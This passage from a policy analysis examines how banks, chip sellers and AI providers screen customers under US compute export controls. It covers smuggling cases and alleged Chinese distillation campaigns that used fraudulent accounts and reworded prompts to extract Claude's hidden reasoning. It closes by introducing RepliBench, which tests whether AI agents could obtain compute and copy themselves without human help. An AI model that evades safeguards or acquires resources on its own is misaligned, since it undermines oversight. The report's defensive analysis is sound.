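McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, then studied what happened when companies whose products the sellers counterfeited acted on this. The companies made test purchases, identified the sellers' banks and complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the accounts. Closing one account achieved little, but persistent complaints and repeated closures did serious damage to the sellers by making it hard to stay in business. Some networks of sellers shut down, while others found new banks, disguised the nature of their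 business or began screening buyers to keep investigators out.

The people behind this campaign bought something, found the account that took the money, and gave the card network specific evidence against it. They were outsiders with a commercial reason to keep detecting these accounts, so the campaign didn't need banks to judge thousands of customers in advance. It is much harder for a bank to decide which of its new customers might commit a crime.

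### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Banks also make the opposite mistake of closing honest customers' accounts. Suppose a small charity's account earns a bank $400 a year, but the charity works in a country that calls for a full review costing $1,500. The bank loses money on the account even if the charity is honest. It can save money by closing the account, and save more by closing every similar account without reviewing any of them. This practice is usually called de-risking.

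In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which a large number of Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction in London that kept its account open. In a 2023 strategy paper on de-risking, the US Treasury found that profitability was the main reason banks dropped such customers. It said the most affected customers were small money-transfer firms, charities working abroad and foreign banks with little business.

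Banks give everyone the same form when they answer an email, whatever the risk, yet they also drop whole groups of customers for being risky. Both practices avoid the expense of examining each customer individually.

A cloud provider would have similar reasons to turn away a small foreign laboratory. If the laboratory spends $300 a month and its ownership takes several days to verify, the provider may lose money on it for years. A customer spending $8.6 million in 90 days is worth a careful check. The Commerce draft would therefore harm small foreign customers most, although they are the least able to train a dangerous model. Egan and Heim's plan avoids most of this harm as long as its threshold stays high.

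Banks could also stop serving the data centres. A small operator in Malaysia with a few Chinese customers might have every licence it needs and still lose its account because the bank considers it too much trouble. It might then move to a local bank that has no dealings with the United States, and US officials would lose whatever information the first bank could have given them.

### How far compute resembles banking

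Large compute customers are much easier to check than bank customers in general, because there are few suppliers and the purchases are big. Payments of a million dollars a month or more leave invoices and bank records. The customer also needs thousands of working chips, which are more like spammers' bank accounts than their web addresses because they are hard to replace at short notice.

The spam sellers were also more vulnerable to payment pressure than a compute customer is, because they needed to take money from large numbers of ordinary people, most of whom had only a card and would give up if it didn't work. Someone who wants to train a model is a single buyer with a strong reason to find another way to pay. A company that loses its bank can ask an affiliate to pay, or ask a reseller to rent the chips under the reseller's name. Pressure on payments should work better against resellers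 that openly sell forbidden access to many customers, since they depend on a steady flow of small payments.

Small model accounts are hard to check for most of the same reasons as retail bank accounts. A subscription may cost $20 a month, far too little to pay for an investigation of the user, and a person who fails one check can open another account with another card. A group that wants heavy model access can spread its use over thousands of accounts, none of which looks unusual to the bank that issued the card.

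Some small chip-rental services accept cryptocurrency, and a customer who pays this way may never have to tell a bank what the money was for. The provider can still ask for identification, and it will probably need a bank to pay for electricity and new chips. But its bank sees one deposit from a cryptocurrency exchange instead of separate payments from named customers. A large provider has little reason to accept cryptocurrency from a customer spending millions, but a small one that is short of business might, and a few hundred of the newest chips are enough to exceed the export threshold.

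## Why do intermediaries cooperate, and when do they stop?

A compute provider that is short of business can earn a good deal from a customer that other providers have turned away. Whether it accepts that customer depends largely on what it would lose if the authorities found out. In economic reasoning, offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the expected penalty, and this applies equally to the firms that are supposed to check them.

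### A simple model of the provider's choice

Suppose a provider would make a profit G from serving a forbidden customer. Let p be the chance that someone discovers this and punishes the provider, and L the loss the provider would then suffer. If it cares only about money, it turns the customer away when

p × L > G

If a provider would earn a $5 million profit from a customer and faces a 2% chance of a $100 million fine for serving it, the expected fine is $2 million, so the provider does better by serving the customer. The fine would deter the provider only if the chance of punishment rose above 5%.

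Now suppose the provider has the same 2% chance of losing its supply of chips, and that this supply is worth $1 billion in future profit. The expected loss is $20 million, four times the profit from the customer, so the provider refuses the customer. Even a 0.5% chance would cancel out the profit. A chip supplier can therefore have more influence over the provider than a regulator does, although it cannot issue fines.

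The model leaves out other reasons why firms accept or refuse customers. Managers may refuse out of principle, or because they fear prison. A salesperson on commission may accept a customer that the company would be better off without. Some firms also have their own reasons for refusing, as Anthropic did when it barred Chinese-owned companies that might copy its AI models. But a government can change the factors that the model does include: the profit, the chance of punishment and the size of the loss.

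### Why fines may be too small

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is larger. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that these penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*.

If a seller keeps a fraction m of each sale as profit, and the fine is twice the value of the sale, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the probability of being fined, p, is greater than m/2. At a 20% profit margin, BIS would have to fine the seller for more than one in ten unlawful sales.

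Smuggling can be far more profitable than that. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally, but one reportedly fetched about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. The difference is about $2.2 million. If BIS based its fine on the international price, the maximum would be $1.2 million, and smuggling would be profitable even if BIS caught every rack. If it used the Chinese price, the maximum would be $5.6 million, and BIS would have to catch about 39% of the racks to cancel out the profit. Courts can also confiscate the proceeds and imprison the people responsible, which probably worries a small smuggler more than a civil fine.

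Large companies have more to lose, and BIS rewards those that report their own violations. In June 2026 it fined the German manufacturer Bosch, which had reported itself, $36 million for shipping about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. That fine was half the value of the goods, whereas Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that too many companies used to see export controls as a "cost of doing business". Total BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). But the big settlements he lists involve chip-making equipment, design software and electronic components, and none involves a data centre that rented compute to the wrong customer.

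### What Nvidia can demand

Most companies that rent out AI chips need Nvidia to keep selling to them. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's sales staff reportedly told cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from customers outside China. TechRadar, citing the Financial Times, says the instruction was only verbal and applied to future agreements anywhere in the world. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked. That article describes the 51% as a share of services rather than revenue.

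The number resembles the more-than-half test in BIS's later interpretation of its 2023 rule, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in avoiding that threshold.

After the government announced its remote-access rule in November, sellers of Nvidia chips became much stricter. They told specialised AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted more chips, according to a CNBC report described by Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The rule itself requires no licence for rentals below its threshold.

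The sellers' caution fits the model. A seller earns nothing extra when a data centre signs a small Chinese customer, but it may face a penalty if that customer turns out to be a large one. It can also sell the same chips to someone else, and CNBC's sources said sellers were already looking for other buyers. Banks drop whole groups of risky customers for similar reasons.

Cloud providers paid some of the cost. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* reports that B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month as Asian operators looked for American customers. Nvidia also reportedly paused server makers' shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

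Nvidia can make partners more likely to be caught breaking the rules, and can make them lose more if they are. It now requires partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

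This depends on Nvidia being willing to lose a sale. A provider that expects Nvidia to keep shipping whatever happens will give little weight to the threat of being cut off.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers, according to records cited in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. It rented computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The US government allowed such rentals for years, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Investigators have been trying to find out whether Megaspeed also sent the chips themselves to China, which it denies.

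Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed when they published the timeline in November 2026.

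The "no sell" listing may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed. UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips* reports that Nvidia also said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion. If both statements are right, Nvidia broke no rule, but Megaspeed lost much less than a company on a "no sell" list might expect.

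On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, on the Entity List. Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent compute in Southeast Asia, according to a source cited in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

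The listing came more than two years after Commerce opened its investigation, and only after news emerged of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. Some US officials suspect her of spying for China. China denies this, and the attorney general has said that investigators have not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board later reinstated him. He has denied knowing of any export violations.

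### Other cases against sellers and resellers

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling. Most of what follows is still an allegation.

The largest case involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder and two other people associated with the company with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. The co-founder denies the charges.

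In a much smaller case in Florida, prosecutors accused four men of exporting 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using false paperwork and a company called Janford Realtor. *DOJ Announces Charges Against 3 Chinese Men*, a Western Journal article based on the Justice Department's November 2025 announcement, reports that the group received $3.89 million by bank transfer from China. Officials blocked two further shipments of newer chips.

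At least one case has led to a conviction. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said the scheme involved completed and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

Prosecutors in Singapore say that companies in the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of servers it bought. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that they allegedly made these statements from November 2023 to February 2025. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two other companies then bought 917 of the servers, worth more than $100 million, from Aperia International. Singapore has charged five people and six companies. Officials say the servers went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips, but they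 have not established where the servers ended up.

In that case, Super Micro is one of the suppliers the defendants allegedly deceived, but its co-founder faces charges in the United States over other sales. A regulator looking only at the paperwork would have trouble telling a deceived supplier from one that preferred not to know.

### BIS's capacity to check

Punishment requires somebody to discover the violation and an official to then act on it. If investigators found 10% of violations and officials acted on a fifth of those, the chance of punishment, p, would be 2%, the figure in the first example.

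BIS has few people for the first part. Kessler said its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million in 2026, with only 25 officials abroad, and more cases and leads than it could handle. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data centre projects. The administration asked Congress for $301 million for 2027, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. A House spending bill would give the whole of BIS $450 million, $215 million more than in 2026, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

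More money alone may not be enough. Between 2013 and 2024, BIS grew from 403 funded positions to 585, but Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needed.

The amount of smuggling suggests that the chance of discovery has been low. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but even the low end is hundreds of times the 400 chips in the Florida case.

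Some former officials say the second part failed too. They told CBS News that dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips stalled in 2025 after interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and that investigators began passing cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations of interference "completely false". The officials spoke anonymously, so their account is hard to check, but the Federal Register shows that Commerce added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year before it listed Megaspeed.

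Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four other parts of the government had wanted to list Megaspeed for months but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Donald Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid damaging relations with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A provider could reasonably conclude from this that it might not be punished even if it were caught.

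Intermediaries also stop cooperating when they think a rule has lapsed. In the confusion over the Diffusion Rule, some sellers apparently supplied Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries without a licence. A single source in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold this way, according to Reuters reporting cited in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). Nvidia said the confusion had not affected it because Commerce had told it about the licence requirement by letter. Letters would have been an easy way to warn the other large sellers too.

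### One careless provider is enough

So far the model has looked at one provider, but a customer can try many. Suppose each of n providers has a probability q of wrongly admitting a forbidden customer. The probability that a single provider refuses is 1 − q. If the providers' decisions are independent, the probability that all of them refuse is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the customer gets in somewhere with probability

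1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each provider makes a mistake 5% of the time, a customer who applies to 30 of them has about a 79% chance of being accepted by at least one.

| Chance that each provider errs | 10 providers | 30 providers | 100 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

If a forbidden customer tried 30 providers, each would have to wrongly admit fewer than one such customer in 580 to keep the chance that at least one admits them down to 5%. The agents in Findley and colleagues' shell-company experiment fell far short of this standard. At the rate they offered anonymous companies to harmless customers, someone who approached 30 agents would have a 93% chance of getting at least one such offer.

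Providers' decisions are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the next, but in practice they are probably related. If all 30 providers used the same identity-checking company and followed its decisions, they would all admit the customer or all refuse, and the chance of getting in would stay at 5%. But a forged document that passed once would then work at all of them.

Customers can also learn from a refusal and improve their story before the next application, which makes the formula too optimistic. Providers can counteract this by sharing information about refusals. The formula counts only providers that could meet the order, so thirty small hosting companies don't count when a customer needs 30,000 connected chips.

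Some providers are also less careful than others. If 30 providers each wrongly admit 1% of forbidden customers, a forbidden customer who tries them all has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. If one of the 30 instead admits half of all forbidden customers, the chance rises to 63%. A regulator with a small staff would do better to find that provider than to make the other 29 slightly more careful.

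Reducing the number of providers helps as well. With an error rate of 5%, going from 30 providers to 15 lowers the customer's chance of getting past at least one of them from 79% to 54%. Nvidia's shorter list of approved buyers could have this effect, though it also leaves honest customers with fewer providers to choose from.

### Intermediaries under another government

Many of the providers that matter to BIS are in countries where its officials cannot simply demand records. In Malaysia, for example, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 12 November 2026 that he could not see what law the government would use to investigate Speedmatrix if the company had bought chips for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Malaysia has controlled the export of American AI chips since 2025, but renting the chips to a Chinese customer does not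 export them.

The minister has since said that Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips, although he had seen no documents showing that anyone had. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he also told data centres they would have to follow American rules if they wanted American chips. Malaysia is thus willing to leave much of the enforcement to the chip seller.

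Malaysia plans to require data centres to declare only the chips that fall under US controls. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted there explained that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, well after BIS's 90-day deadline for operators.

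On 1 December the Malaysian minister asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The American government wants data centres in Malaysia to name their customers, but the Malaysian government needs American help to find out who buys from the data centres' suppliers.

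Singapore has been able to act without enforcing American law because lying to a supplier about who will use its servers is fraud under Singapore's own law, whatever the reason for the lie. This works well against a buyer who makes a false statement, but it would not help against a data centre that tells its supplier it rents chips to a Chinese company.

A host government can also penalise firms for cooperating. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out or assist discriminatory restrictions that foreign states impose on Chinese citizens and organisations. Victims may sue for damages in Chinese courts. In March 2025, ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported that China had tightened its sanctions regime with a law that lets it freeze the assets of companies under Chinese sanctions. The state-run Global Times'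 *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reported that the Chinese commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures after BIS published the remote-access rule.

If refusing a customer has an expected cost C, the provider refuses only when p × L > G + C. Suppose the provider that stands to lose $1 billion of chip supply also has $200 million of business in China, and a 10% chance of losing it by turning the customer away. Refusing then has an expected cost of $20 million. With the $5 million of lost profit, the total is $25 million, which is more than the $20 million expected loss from serving the customer. A small Malaysian operator with no assets in China has much less to fear from Chinese law, though it may still lose its Chinese customers.

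### How hard may American officials press?

The US government also faces limits. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, against Maria Vullo. The NRA alleged that, while she was New York's chief financial regulator, Vullo threatened insurers with enforcement and offered one of them leniency on unrelated violations to make them drop the NRA because of its political advocacy.

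The justices held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not coerce those companies to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's power over the company, any threatened consequences, the wording and tone of the message, and how the company understood it.

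An ordinary export rule would probably survive this test, because it depends on where a customer's parent company is and what chips the customer uses. The result would be different if officials privately told a cloud company to cut off an American AI developer that had criticised the government, and hinted at trouble with the cloud company's own licences. The developer could sue but might not win damages. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claim because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

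In an August 2025 executive order on fair access to banking, Trump told federal regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to press banks over their customers. He also told them to look for banks that had refused service because of customers' political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank disfavoured for political reasons. A bank can still refuse a data centre that breaks export law or won't explain its ownership, but an examiner can no longer press a bank over a customer just because renting out AI chips looks bad.

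The order does not cover cloud companies or chip sellers. Nvidia can put a customer on its "no sell" list without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and a customer that suspects official pressure would have to prove it. Even then, *Vullo* would help only if the officials were trying to punish the customer's speech. A foreign company outside the United States would have an even weaker case, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

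## What happens when customers use false or borrowed identities?

A customer that a provider would turn away may still get access under another name. The clearest evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from 2026, when Anthropic and three US government agencies accused Chinese AI companies of using false accounts to copy American models.

The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Developers often distill models they own to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies, so a Chinese developer that wanted Claude's answers had to hide its identity.

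### Four kinds of false customer

An applicant can use an invented identity, of a person or a company, as long as the provider asks for little more than an email address and a payment card. Checking the details against a passport or company register should expose it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes services that opened thousands of accounts with false identities, often using fake or stolen cards.

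A borrowed identity belongs to a real person who has lent it, sold it or had it stolen. The documents are genuine, so they will pass a check against a register. A live selfie can catch a thief whose face doesn't match the passport, but a willing lender can take the selfie and then hand over the account. A thief can also avoid the check by stealing the login details of a customer who has already passed it. In one of Anthropic's cases, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

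A front company is lawfully registered but acts for someone it doesn't name. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a shell company that didn't disclose its parent and sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations passing through the service and train on them. The shell company's director could have passed an identity check with a genuine passport, so only a check on who owned the company would have helped.

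A reseller may hide its customers' names while giving its own real name or a false one. One account in Anthropic's report, opened with a randomly generated email address, served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

### The grey market in model access

Chinese developers mostly used resellers to reach American models, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. It describes a grey market of "transfer stations", services that pass a customer's requests on to an American model so that the model's developer sees the service's accounts and not the customer. Requests also travelled through cloud companies and through aggregators, which offer many developers' models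 in one place and automatically obscure details about the user. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers.

Some resellers also keep the conversations that pass through them, often without telling the users, and sell them as training data. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such transcripts from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so checks on account holders wouldn't find it.

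Sometimes the person typing a question didn't know which model would receive it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was asking Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Moonshot was using a Claude account under a false name, and the customer himself had never tried to become Anthropic's customer.

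### Who accused whom

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

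Anthropic identified these customers from their activity after it had admitted them. It relied on internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity also fitted its published product plans.

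None of the three companies had replied to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* also found no public response from any of them.

Other American developers had similar complaints. Google had reported more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models, according to The Hacker News. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

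By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, and it gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

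These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime.

NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. StepFun is not on Anthropic's list of seven. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI.

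The advisory has some careless details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. It also counts GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although anyone may download that model from OpenAI without an account. These slips are a reason to be cautious about the model-by-model lists, but they don't undermine the general accusation.

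Outsiders have also questioned how much the Chinese companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called the effect of the February campaigns very mixed and DeepSeek's use "quite small". Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company couldn't measure them precisely. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has a commercial interest in describing their gains as large. The number of exchanges is more certain than the benefit, because Anthropic can count requests on its own systems.

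### How much each false account did

February's 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Klein said the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. If the average was a month, each account made about 22 requests a day, as a busy programmer might.

The same division is harder for Alibaba because the total number of accounts behind its 151 million exchanges is unclear. On its busiest day, it made nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. It used more accounts than that overall. One pool alone contained nearly 5,000, and Alibaba moved to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. If it used 10,000 accounts in all, the average was about 15,000 exchanges per account, more than 20 times the February average. Matching the February average would have taken more than 225,000 accounts.

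Anthropic's figures for three other companies show that heavy use of each account wasn't the rule:

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | 670 | 22, if it lasted a month |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning for ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
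| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests for ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

Alibaba and Zhipu made far more exchanges with each false identity than the companies in the February report did, which makes a good forgery more affordable. If a convincing identity costs $50, it adds about 7 cents to the cost of each exchange when the account makes 670 of them, but only a third of a cent when it makes 15,000. A stricter document check that raised the price of an identity would therefore have been less of a burden to Alibaba than to a company that used each account lightly.

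Heavy use is easier to notice, though. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at the maximum allowed, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. These checks would help against accounts like Alibaba's but would probably miss most of Moonshot's, which averaged six requests a day.

### Why banning accounts one by one failed

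An organisation whose account is banned can open another. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. The network mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. If its accounts lasted ten days on average, it would have needed 2,000 new ones a day to stay the same size. A firm whose business is opening accounts can do that if each application takes only a few minutes.

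Anthropic responded in February by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudulent customers had used most. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, came a few months later. The stricter checks may have stopped some applicants, but thousands of others still got in.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave biology researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. It also worked with other companies to take down the connections that hid the users' location. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

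By September, Anthropic was trying to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so it could act against them all at once. But resellers can pay in many ways and reach Claude through several companies, so they have no weak point like the few banks that spam sellers relied on.

A customer renting compute for a large training run would find it much harder to rely on many small accounts, because 5,000 accounts with different providers don't provide one connected cluster. It would do better with one front company that can pass a careful check, so for large rentals, identifying beneficial owners matters more than catching invented names.

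### What changed in October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the figure refers to reasoning tokens, the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers.

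Reasoning is especially valuable for training because it shows another model how to reach an answer. Anthropic had already begun to hide most of it and give users a summary instead, but Moonshot and DeepSeek had found ways to recover the full reasoning. Another company tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests to find which would reveal it, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

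The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* sorts the October measures into three groups. Anthropic now controls how reasoning data can move between accounts, which makes the recovery methods harder to use. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic also bans persistent abusers, caps their use or charges them for blocked requests.

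None of these measures is a better identity check. Neither newspaper gives a percentage for each group, so the reduction can't be divided exactly among the groups. But the main figure counts extracted reasoning, so a false customer who keeps an account and gets no reasoning from it lowers the figure as much as one whom Anthropic bans. Most of the reduction therefore probably came from making the output less useful to distillers. Bans helped to an unknown extent, and nothing suggests that stricter document checks made a measurable difference.

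Anthropic uses identity checks against distillation, but only after an account shows some other sign of trouble. It says its systems can require identification from accounts that appear to be reselling Claude or connecting from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans those that fail. The check makes a suspicious account harder to keep, although a borrowed identity may still pass.

Even a 90% reduction could leave a lot of data. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 15 million, nearly as many as the combined total for all three companies in the February report. The comparison is rough because the October figure counts reasoning tokens, not exchanges. Distillers can still train on Claude's ordinary answers, and they have adapted to earlier defences.

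Customers who use false identities may also switch to another model or supplier. Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills after the model's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's results. Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. Kraakman's condition that a wrongdoer must not be able to find another supplier applies to model safeguards as much as to identity checks.

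The classifier seems to do little harm to honest customers. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times. If that is the share of legitimate requests blocked, fewer than 1 in 1,000 are affected. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers go further and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That seems riskier, because an honest customer who is wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal.

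The defences also cost Anthropic money. The Tribune reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. Anthropic had its own reason to accept the loss, but a cloud company renting chips to a disguised customer may not have one. The cloud company also can't easily make a chip less useful for training without affecting the customer's other work.

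### When one answer is enough

Protecting a model's reasoning works against distillation because distillers need an enormous number of useful transcripts. It helps much less when a single answer could be dangerous. Anthropic describes a customer of the shared account mentioned above who used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Claude produced the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans in about an hour.

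Anthropic's biological classifier didn't block work that aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. A legitimate laboratory and a weapons programme might ask for identical help, so a provider can't always tell from the text of the request which one is asking.

Anthropic concluded that access to advanced biology capabilities would require evidence about the user's account and institution, and stored records to detect misuse. It also found that some users reached Claude through services that retained no data, so it had little to examine afterwards. Identity checks are therefore hard to replace in this field, and a reseller that hides its customers does more harm here than in distillation.

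### When the applicant is an AI

An applicant for compute might also be an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, used 86 tasks to test skills that an agent would need to copy itself without human help: obtaining money and compute, copying a model's files, installing the copy on other machines and keeping it running. Some tasks involved know-your-customer checks.

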